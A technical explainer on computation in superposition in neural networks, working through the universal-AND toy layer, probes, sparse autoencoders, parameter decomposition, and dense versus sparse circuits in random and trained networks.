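The activations are also close to a sum of these directions, with each pair represented by a vector that has a 1 at every shared neuron and a 0 elsewhere. If features 1, 2 and 3 are on, the vectors for the three active pairs add up to the layer's activations except at the two or three neurons that connect to all three features, where the sum is 3 and the activation is 2. We can therefore describe the layer's state by listing about 145 active neurons or, almost as accurately, three conjunctions. According to the original forum post, the same is true of large layers.

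Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic. Superposition was proposed to explain them, but Shi and colleagues point out that they can occur without it. For example, if two features lie at right angles in a space of two neurons, and each feature's direction is halfway between the axes, both neurons are polysemantic. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this for the conjunctions in the universal-AND layer, because there are 49,995,000 of them and only 20,000 axes.

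A conjunction in this layer consists of a direction across many neurons together with the input weights that feed those neurons. The direction gives 1 AND 2 only because all 50 neurons connect to both features. If we redrew the input weights of feature 2 and kept the old read-off vector, the read-off with both features on would be about 0.05 instead of 1.

### The objection from exact neuron descriptions

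One could object that every neuron in the layer already has a clear meaning, since it counts the active features on its list beyond the first. That description is exact on every input, sparse or dense, whereas the conjunctions are only approximations.

The neuron descriptions also look much shorter. Recording which features each of the 20,000 neurons connects to takes about 57 million bits. Recording the 50 shared neurons of each of the 49,995,000 pairs separately would take about 25 billion bits, more than 400 times as many. If the neuron descriptions are exact, complete and that much shorter, superposition seems to be something the researcher has read into the layer.

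Hänni, Mendel and Vaintrob raise this objection in the original forum post and accept part of it. They make a similar count of bits for large layers and agree that it can favour the neurons. They also consider a neuron whose listed features form a natural family, where having any two of them makes an image a picture of a dog. If the rest of the network uses that fact, they think it would be silly to describe the neuron's output in terms of pairwise ANDs. They defend the conjunctions when the lists are not natural families, or when later parts of the network plausibly take the ANDs as inputs. They expect such cases to be common if superposition is common.

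The bit count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 57 million bits of wiring determine every read-off vector, so the 25 billion bits don't need to be stored. Whether a list forms a natural family is also an unreliable test, since it depends on which families people have named.

The better test is what later neurons take as input. Suppose a later neuron has a weight of 1/50 on each of the 50 neurons that features 1 and 2 share, and 0 on all others. Its input is the average of 50 counts, each over a different list of 500 features. Together those lists include about 92% of all the features, so the exact description involves more than 9,000 of them. To understand what this later neuron responds to, we need the approximate description, 1 AND 2, which involves only two features and is typically off by 0.1 or less on inputs with three features on.

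With different later weights, neither description would be very useful. For example, a later neuron might add up all 20,000 activations. The total averages 50 with two features on, about 148 with three and 290 with four, which is close to 50 times the number of active pairs. The neuron therefore responds to the number of active pairs, regardless of which pairs they are.

The objection is right that the layer alone does not single out the conjunctions as its features, but it fails for a network whose later weights read conjunctions. The claim that such networks are the usual case is the weakest part of the reply, because it assumes that superposition is common, which a sceptic would dispute. How often the later weights of trained networks read conjunctions is an empirical question.

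### What neuron labels leave out

Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for a theme. Among a million random inputs with three features on, about 125 give a neuron in this layer its maximum output of 2. Each of the neuron's 500 features appears in fewer than one of these inputs on average, so the inputs share no theme. A researcher might give up on the neuron or mistake chance similarities for a pattern.

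If we labeled the neurons with all 20,000 exact lists, we could predict every activation in the layer, but we still would not know whether the network uses 1 AND 2, 1 AND 3 or neither.

Looking at groups of neurons instead of single neurons helps only if the groups are small enough to find. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found features that a small set of neurons represented but no single neuron did. Hänni and colleagues expect few sparse features to be this localised in networks that rely heavily on superposition. The example layer spreads each conjunction over 50 neurons, and there are far too many sets of 50 to search. Trained networks may spread conjunctions even more widely. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes a network in which every neuron is useful for every output.

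### Features that a probe finds but the network does not use

A linear probe avoids the search because the researcher chooses a property in advance and fits the probe to inputs labelled for it. A probe on the universal-AND layer could detect any of the 49,995,000 conjunctions. It could also detect the exclusive or (XOR) of any two features if the network carries the original features past the layer.

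The rest of the network may use only a few of these ANDs. Suppose the next layer has 20,000 neurons and each adds up ten ANDs. The rest of the network then uses at most 200,000 ANDs, or 0.4% of the total. A probe for a randomly chosen AND would succeed, even though there is at least a 99.6% chance that no later neuron was built to use that AND.

In 2024 Sam Marks reported something like this in the language model Llama 2 13B. Marks gave the model statements about which country a city is in. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half of each group contained the word "not". A linear probe could detect almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. The model has no obvious reason to compute this XOR. Marks got similar results for every pair of properties tried.

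Hänni and colleagues suggest an explanation. They prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs available by default, as the next section describes. Each XOR is then a linear combination of the AND and the two features, so a probe could find XORs that training never selected for. They conclude that even a direction that explains 80% of the variance in a concept may not be strong evidence that the model uses the concept.

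One of Marks's controls counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which random weights are enough. Marks shuffled the model's weights and repeated the test. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the probe for their XOR was at most 75% accurate. A probe can reach that accuracy without any XOR information by detecting OR, which differs from XOR in only one of the four cases. The control does not contradict the theorem, which covers a single layer with few active features, but something about the trained weights seems to matter. Marks suggested that the model computes many useful features that happen to correlate with the AND of the two properties, and that a probe can add them up. In that case too, the model need not use the XOR itself.

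The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of directions and reconstruct each activation vector from a few of them. The universal-AND layer's activations are nearly a sum of the directions for the active pairs, so an autoencoder with a long enough list could find those directions whether or not the network used them. Hänni and colleagues therefore doubt that the network uses all the features autoencoders find. They also recommend longer lists, growing with the square of the layer's width, because they estimate that a network can compute with about that many features. A longer list may well include more of the features the network uses, but it would not show which ones those are.

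Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature from its presence in the activations, at the bottom, to an explanation of the network's computation, at the top. They place a successful probe near the bottom. A claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour. For 1 AND 2, one could subtract the conjunction's direction as described above and see whether the output changes.

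### Looking for the unit in the weights

Two networks can have the same universal-AND layer and differ only in their later weights, so that a later neuron takes 1 AND 2 as input in one network but no neuron does in the other. The layer's activations are identical in both networks on every input, so no analysis of those activations alone could tell the networks apart.

Parameter decomposition instead aims to split a network's parameters into parts that each carry out one piece of the computation, whichever neurons or layers those parts run through. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first of the methods discussed here, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Its components are meant to be faithful (they add up to the network's actual parameters), minimal (as few as possible are needed on any one input) and simple.

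*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method easier to scale by testing directly whether each part is needed. It defines a part's causal importance on an input by how much of the part can be removed without changing the output, and it estimates this by removing random combinations of parts during training. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) instead uses low-rank directions in parameter space as its units. It chooses them so that, for any given input, a subset can reconstruct the gradient of a loss that compares the network's output with a reference output.

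The most recent version, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), adds the stricter requirement that any set of components containing the important ones must reproduce the network's output, even if an adversary chooses which of the others to remove. The method builds its components from rank-one pieces of each weight matrix. A rank-one piece takes in one direction of the input and writes to one direction of the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which the method needs to handle superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found most of the pieces interpretable.

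None of these methods appears to have been tested on the universal-AND layer. The toy models in the first two papers include the storage model of Elhage and colleagues, networks whose representations are spread across layers, and a "compressed computation" model meant to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. The last is the closest to the universal AND, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* disputes that it computes in superposition.

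The layer would make a good test for decomposition methods, because we can work out what a decomposition should find. If we split the input weight matrix by columns, each piece holds all the connections of one feature. On an input with three features on, only three of the 10,000 pieces matter. The others multiply inputs that are zero, so removing any combination of them changes nothing. If we split the matrix by neurons instead, about 145 pieces would matter. The best units for the input weights are therefore the features, rather than neurons or conjunctions.

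Conjunctions would appear in the next weight matrix, where a natural piece combines the read-off vector of one AND with the later neurons that receive it. Only ANDs that the network uses would have such a piece. If there were 200,000 pieces, they would far outnumber the rows and columns of a 20,000 × 20,000 matrix, but the method of Bushnaq and colleagues allows this.

However, these pieces would not be completely inactive when their ANDs are absent. When three features are on, including one feature of a pair, that pair's piece still passes on about 0.10. These errors all have the same sign, so an adversary who removes many pieces at once could noticeably change a later neuron's input. The method would then have to count some of these pieces as active or tolerate a larger error.

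Interference also makes it hard to trace connections through the layer. To measure the connection between a feature and a later neuron, we can multiply the two weights along each path through the layer and add up the products. If the later neuron takes only 1 AND 2 as input, the sum is 1 for each of features 1 and 2 and about 0.05 for each of the other 9,998. The unintended connections add up to about 500 and the intended ones to 2, but the intended ones still stand out because few of the others exceed 0.2. Unintended connections like these come from features sharing neurons and have no function of their own. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes them as a central obstacle to understanding a model's circuits in general, as opposed to explaining its behaviour on one example.

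That changes if the later neuron adds up 100 ANDs that share no features. The strengths for the 200 intended features average 5.95 and those for the other 9,800 average 5.00, with a standard deviation of about 0.31 in both groups. A cutoff halfway between the averages picks out about 190 of the intended features and about 600 others.

Testing pairs of features works much better. The test averages the later neuron's weights on the neurons that each pair shares. This average is at least 0.02 for each of the 100 ANDs that the later neuron adds up, and about 0.005 for a typical other pair, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014. The gap separates the two groups cleanly, even among 49,995,000 candidates. But the test requires knowing what the features are and that the later neuron combines pairs of them. In a trained network, an interpretability method would have to discover both.

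## Dense random weights and trained networks

In the layers described so far, each neuron connects to a small random subset of the features. This sparse wiring kept the proof short, because few active features reach any one neuron, but a layer can compute the universal AND without it. Theorem 3 of Hänni and colleagues covers a layer in which every neuron connects to every feature, with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and all biases set to zero. Engineers usually initialise networks in much this way, so the theorem suggests that pairwise ANDs may be readable from an untrained layer.

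### Reading a pair from the signs of its weights

In a dense layer, every neuron connects to both features of every pair, so no pair has its own set of shared neurons. The read-off for k AND l uses the signs of the weights instead. It adds the activations of the neurons whose weights on k and l have the same sign, subtracts the activations of the others, and multiplies the result by a constant.

This read-off is zero on average, by symmetry, unless k and l are both on. Suppose k is off, and flip the sign of its weight at every neuron. The activations do not change, because those weights multiply zero. But the read-off now subtracts every neuron it used to add and adds every neuron it used to subtract, so its value changes sign. The original and flipped weights are equally likely to be drawn, so the positive and negative values average to zero. The same argument works if l is off.

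If both features are on, flipping a sign does change the activations. Take the case where no other feature is on. At a given neuron, let a be the size of the larger of the two weights and b the size of the smaller. Four cases are equally likely:

| Weights on k and l | Neuron's output | Effect on the read-off |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | a + b | + (a + b) |
| Both negative | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite signs, larger one positive | a − b | − (a − b) |
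| Opposite signs, larger one negative | 0 | 0 |

The average effect is (a + b − a + b)/4, or b/2, which is positive.

Other active features add an amount z to the neuron's total. If z is above a + b, the ReLU passes the total unchanged in all four cases, so the four effects cancel. If z is below −(a + b), the output is zero in all four. Only neurons with z between these limits contribute to the signal, because the ReLU treats the four cases differently only in that range, and their contribution is always positive.

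### The signal, the scatter and the number of neurons

The calculations from here to the end of the next subsection are not in the paper. We can scale the weights to variance 1 without changing the result, because the read-off has its own scaling constant. The smaller magnitude of two such weights averages 2(√2 − 1)/√π, or about 0.467, so the mean signal per neuron is half of that, about 0.234.

With two features on, a neuron's total has variance 2 and is positive half the time, so its output has a mean square of 1. Each neuron's contribution therefore has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.234²), or 0.972, about four times the signal of 0.234. Averaging over d neurons and dividing by 0.234, so that a true AND reads 1, gives a standard deviation of about 4.2/√d. Reducing it to 0.05 requires about 7,000 neurons.

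More active features weaken the signal and add noise:

| Features on | Mean signal per neuron | Scatter of the read-off | Neurons for a scatter of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.234 | 4.2/√d | 7,000 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 7.2/√d | 21,000 |
| 5 | 0.122 | 12.9/√d | 66,000 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 26.9/√d | 290,000 |

With s features on, the signal approaches 0.25/√s and the scatter approaches 2.8s/√d. The paper's appendix gives an error of order √(s/d) for this part, but its last step omits a factor of about √s, which is needed because the read-off must be scaled up as the signal shrinks. This omission doesn't affect the theorem, because the theorem keeps s fixed.

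### Dense and sparse layers compared

The earlier example had 10,000 features, 20,000 neurons and three features on. A dense random layer of that size has a scatter of about 0.05 on every pair, whether both, one or neither of its features is on. The 0/1 layer overestimates a pair's AND by 0.10 on average when one of its features is on, but by only 0.007 when neither is. The dense layer is therefore better for the 29,991 pairs with one active feature and worse for the 50 million with none. About 10,000 neurons are active in the dense layer, compared with about 145 in the 0/1 layer.

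The dense layer's errors are negative as often as positive, so they mostly cancel when read-offs are added up. The sum of all 49,995,000 read-offs should be 3. With the 0/1 layer it was about 371,000, while with the dense layer it would typically be off by about 360.

By a union bound, about 335,000 dense neurons are enough to guarantee an error of at most ⅛ on every pair and every input with exactly three features on. The 0/1 layer needs about 200,000 for the same error, once we subtract a constant from each read-off. At an error of ε = 0.02, the dense layer needs fewer neurons, about 13 million against 50 million for the 0/1 layer, because its width grows as 1/ε² and the 0/1 layer's as 1/ε³. According to the rank argument for the fixed task, no layer can improve much on 1/ε², so dense random weights come close to the best possible dependence on the error.

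The dense layer also keeps the original features, which the 0/1 layer loses. Feature k can be recovered by multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight on k and averaging over the neurons. The expected result is ½ if k is on and 0 if it is off, regardless of how many other features are on. A later neuron can therefore compute the exclusive or of two features from this layer alone.

### When the number of active features varies

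The read-off has one scaling constant, but the signal depends on how many features are on. If the constant is right for ten active features, then when only the two features in a pair are on, the read-off for that pair gives 0.234/0.083, or about 2.8, instead of 1. The proof sketch of Theorem 3 does not address this problem. The appendix handles it by assuming that all inputs have nearly the same length, which for nearly orthogonal feature directions means nearly the same number of active features.

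For inputs of varying length, Hänni and colleagues put a "norm-balancer" network before the AND layer. It first estimates the length of the input by adding up the outputs of a random ReLU layer. A second layer computes how much length is missing and adds a vector to make up the difference, along a random direction that is nearly orthogonal to every feature. If ten features may be on and only two are, the squared length is 2, so the network adds a vector of squared length 8. The AND layer then behaves as if eight other features were on. This brings the network from one layer to three.

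The normalisation built into most transformers does not have the same effect, because it rescales the whole input to a fixed length. When only two features are active, this makes them stronger but does not activate any others. In a layer scaled for ten active features, the readout for that pair would be about 6.3.

For a small fixed s, a different read-off makes the extra layers unnecessary. This is again not in the paper, although its appendix notes that a read-off can use the product of the two weights instead of the product's sign. When a third feature joins an active pair, the average reading falls from 0.234 to 0.169 with signs and from 0.282 to 0.230 with products. Because the two readings fall by different proportions, a weighted difference can cancel the change. 10.4 times the product reading minus 8.3 times the sign reading averages about 1 in both cases, and still averages zero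 when either feature of the pair is off. The scatter rises to as much as 14/√d, so keeping it to 0.05 takes about 83,000 neurons instead of 21,000. Larger values of s need more terms, which increase the scatter further.

The sign read-off also works when features share input dimensions. A neuron's effective weight on a feature is the dot product of the neuron's input weights with the feature's direction. If the input weights are normally distributed, the effective weights are too, and they are nearly independent if the feature directions are nearly orthogonal. An overlap of μ between directions adds an error of order sμ. Inactive features contribute nothing to the neuron's total, which is how Corollary 4 reaches a width of m^c for any c > 0.

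### A trained layer and a frozen one

The theorem grew out of an experiment. In the comments on the original forum post, one of the designers reported that they had trained networks with a narrow hidden layer on the universal AND and on the corresponding task for exclusive or. They then reset the first layer to random values, froze it, and trained only the read-offs, which gave errors about as small as training the whole network. Hänni later found the argument for random weights.

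The researchers called the evidence weak because they did not yet know how small an error should count as having learned the task. All but a few of the errors for AND were below the baseline of ¼. The result for exclusive or is stronger evidence, since no linear estimate from the raw inputs does better than a constant.

Whatever the exact size of the errors, a good read-off from a trained layer does not show that training produced the ANDs, so a researcher should first try the same read-off on a random layer of the same width.

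### What training finds

In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas examined the weights of trained networks. Each network had 100 features with their own input coordinates, one ReLU layer, and a trained linear read-out for every pair of features. In the main experiments, exactly three features were on and the layer had 1,000 neurons, but other runs used 20 to 10,000 neurons. The loss was a squared error, weighted to give equal importance to three groups of pairs: those with both features on, one on, and neither on. Without this weighting, the many pairs with neither feature on would have dominated the loss. Training also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

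The dense weights that the networks learned took roughly two values at each neuron, one positive and one negative, with no visible pattern in which feature got which. Representative values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, and the analysis uses a bias of 0.05. For any pair, this divides the neurons into four classes. Class A has the positive weight on both features, class C has the negative weight on both, and classes B1 and B2 have one of each. If no other features are on, the classes respond as follows:

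| Features on | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND. The trained read-outs closely match this combination, which again adds the neurons whose weights have the same sign and subtracts the others. By the same symmetry argument, if the second feature is off, classes A and B1 respond identically on average, as do B2 and C, whatever other features are on.

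With these values, one active feature with a negative weight is enough to make a neuron output zero. If three features are on and all have positive weights, the neuron outputs 3 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. If one of them has the negative weight, the total is 0.2 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0. So a neuron is active exactly when none of the active features is among the quarter with negative weights. A neuron in the 0/1 layer is instead active when at least two active features are on its list.

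Other combinations of the four classes give other logical functions. For example, exclusive or is (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C). *Compressed Computation* notes that exclusive or needs larger weights than a single feature, so a probe with a penalty on large weights would tend to learn the single feature instead.

### Why the trained circuit is dense

Newgas estimates the variance of the read-offs as order s²/d for the dense circuit and order s/(√d log²m) for the sparse one with the paper's connection probability. By these estimates, the dense circuit has lower variance when s is below about √d/log²m. Its individual neurons are noisier, but each read-off averages over all of them. The dense estimate implies a standard deviation of order s/√d, which matches the form of the 2.8s/√d scatter for random normal weights.

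This criterion does not explain the main experiment, though. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, √d/log²m is about 1.5, and three features were on. The formula leaves out constants, and the paper's rule would set the connection probability to 0.67, which is hardly sparse. A direct calculation for this size, not in either paper, is more informative. It compares 0/1 wiring at p = 0.1 with the two-valued weights above, placed at random. Each entry gives the mean error and its standard deviation:

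| Features of the pair that are on | 0/1 wiring | Dense two-valued weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.10 ± 0.09 | 0 ± 0.02 |
| One | 0.20 ± 0.13 | 0 ± 0.06 |
| Neither | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0 ± 0.11 |

If the three cases are weighted equally, as in the training loss, the root-mean-square error is about 0.16 for the 0/1 wiring and 0.07 for the dense weights. Subtracting the best constant lowers the 0/1 wiring's error only to about 0.12. But if every pair is weighted equally, the 0/1 wiring does better, with an error of about 0.08 compared with 0.11 for the dense weights. The dense circuit's advantage therefore depends partly on how Newgas weighted the loss. That weighting is reasonable if later neurons mostly use ANDs that are often on, but less reasonable if they add up many ANDs that are rarely on.

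The loss also explains the additive estimate of roughly 0.4(x + y) that some networks learned when ten or more features were on. Among estimates of the form c(x + y), c = 0.4 minimises the squared error when the three cases count equally.

The networks stayed dense even with as many neurons as pairs, when they could have given each pair its own neuron and made no errors. By the calculation above, a dense layer of 5,000 neurons would still have typical errors of 0.05 for pairs with neither feature on, so accuracy was not the only influence on the circuit. Newgas suggests that weight decay favours dense circuits, because spreading a computation over many small weights reduces the penalty. The experiments therefore do not show that a dense circuit is the most accurate one possible.

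The two-valued pattern does not seem essential. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the read-out, the read-out weights followed a similar pattern, and two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. In an earlier forum write-up, Newgas reported that the two values became less distinct when the number of active features varied during training. Newgas does not expect the two values to appear outside toy models. The paper does not explain why training settles on these particular values, and Newgas describes its variance estimates as approximations without rigorous proof.

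### A related toy model

Researchers have disagreed about whether a similar toy model computes in superposition. Braun and colleagues, studying parameter decomposition, trained a network with 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features, and it did better than it would have by computing 50 of them perfectly and ignoring the rest. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, first reported in 2025, Jai Bhagat and colleagues traced this advantage to the labels, because the network's residual connection had in effect added a linear mixture of the other features to each target. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then trained a version without the mixture on the fourth power of the error instead of its square,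 which increases the penalty for ignoring half the features because large errors count for more. According to Shi and colleagues, this version spread the error almost evenly over all 100 features and used five to seven neurons for each. Moving one feature's activations to another feature's neurons made the network output the second feature in every pair tested. This is good evidence that the small network computes in superposition, although its outputs are too weak, at about 0.81 of the correct value.

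The codes in that network look more like the 0/1 wiring than Newgas's dense circuit does, since each feature has large weights on about an eighth of the neurons. But the network computes only 100 outputs, one per feature, whereas the universal AND computes 4,950. Adler and colleagues found a third arrangement in 2025, when they trained two-layer networks on formulas made of chosen ANDs. Shi and colleagues report that the signs of the learned weights showed output channels, in which each AND has its own set of neurons. So training can produce sparse or dense circuits, depending on the task and the loss.

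### From toy models to language models

Hänni and colleagues argue that real networks may well use something like their construction, because random layers already compute the universal AND. The theorem makes it plausible that a language model's layers contain many readable ANDs and that training could strengthen the useful ones instead of building them from scratch, but it does not show that later layers read these ANDs.

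The evidence from language models is indirect. If a model computes in superposition over many layers, it needs some way to remove small errors, so small changes to its activations should have little effect on its output. In 2023, Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around the activation vectors of GPT-2 small, within which the output hardly changed. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that point to error correction specific to individual features in large language models. But error correction would also be useful for stored features, so finding it does not show that a model computes ANDs with shared neurons.

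A more direct test would identify features that enter a layer of a trained language model and check whether later weights combine that layer's neurons in the way needed to read off ANDs. None of the studies discussed here has done this. Newgas gave each feature its own input coordinate and required every AND as output, whereas a language model's features probably share dimensions and its later layers may need only a few of the ANDs. Newgas's networks also had a single ReLU layer, so the experiments could not test whether training would produce networks that keep errors from building up over many layers.
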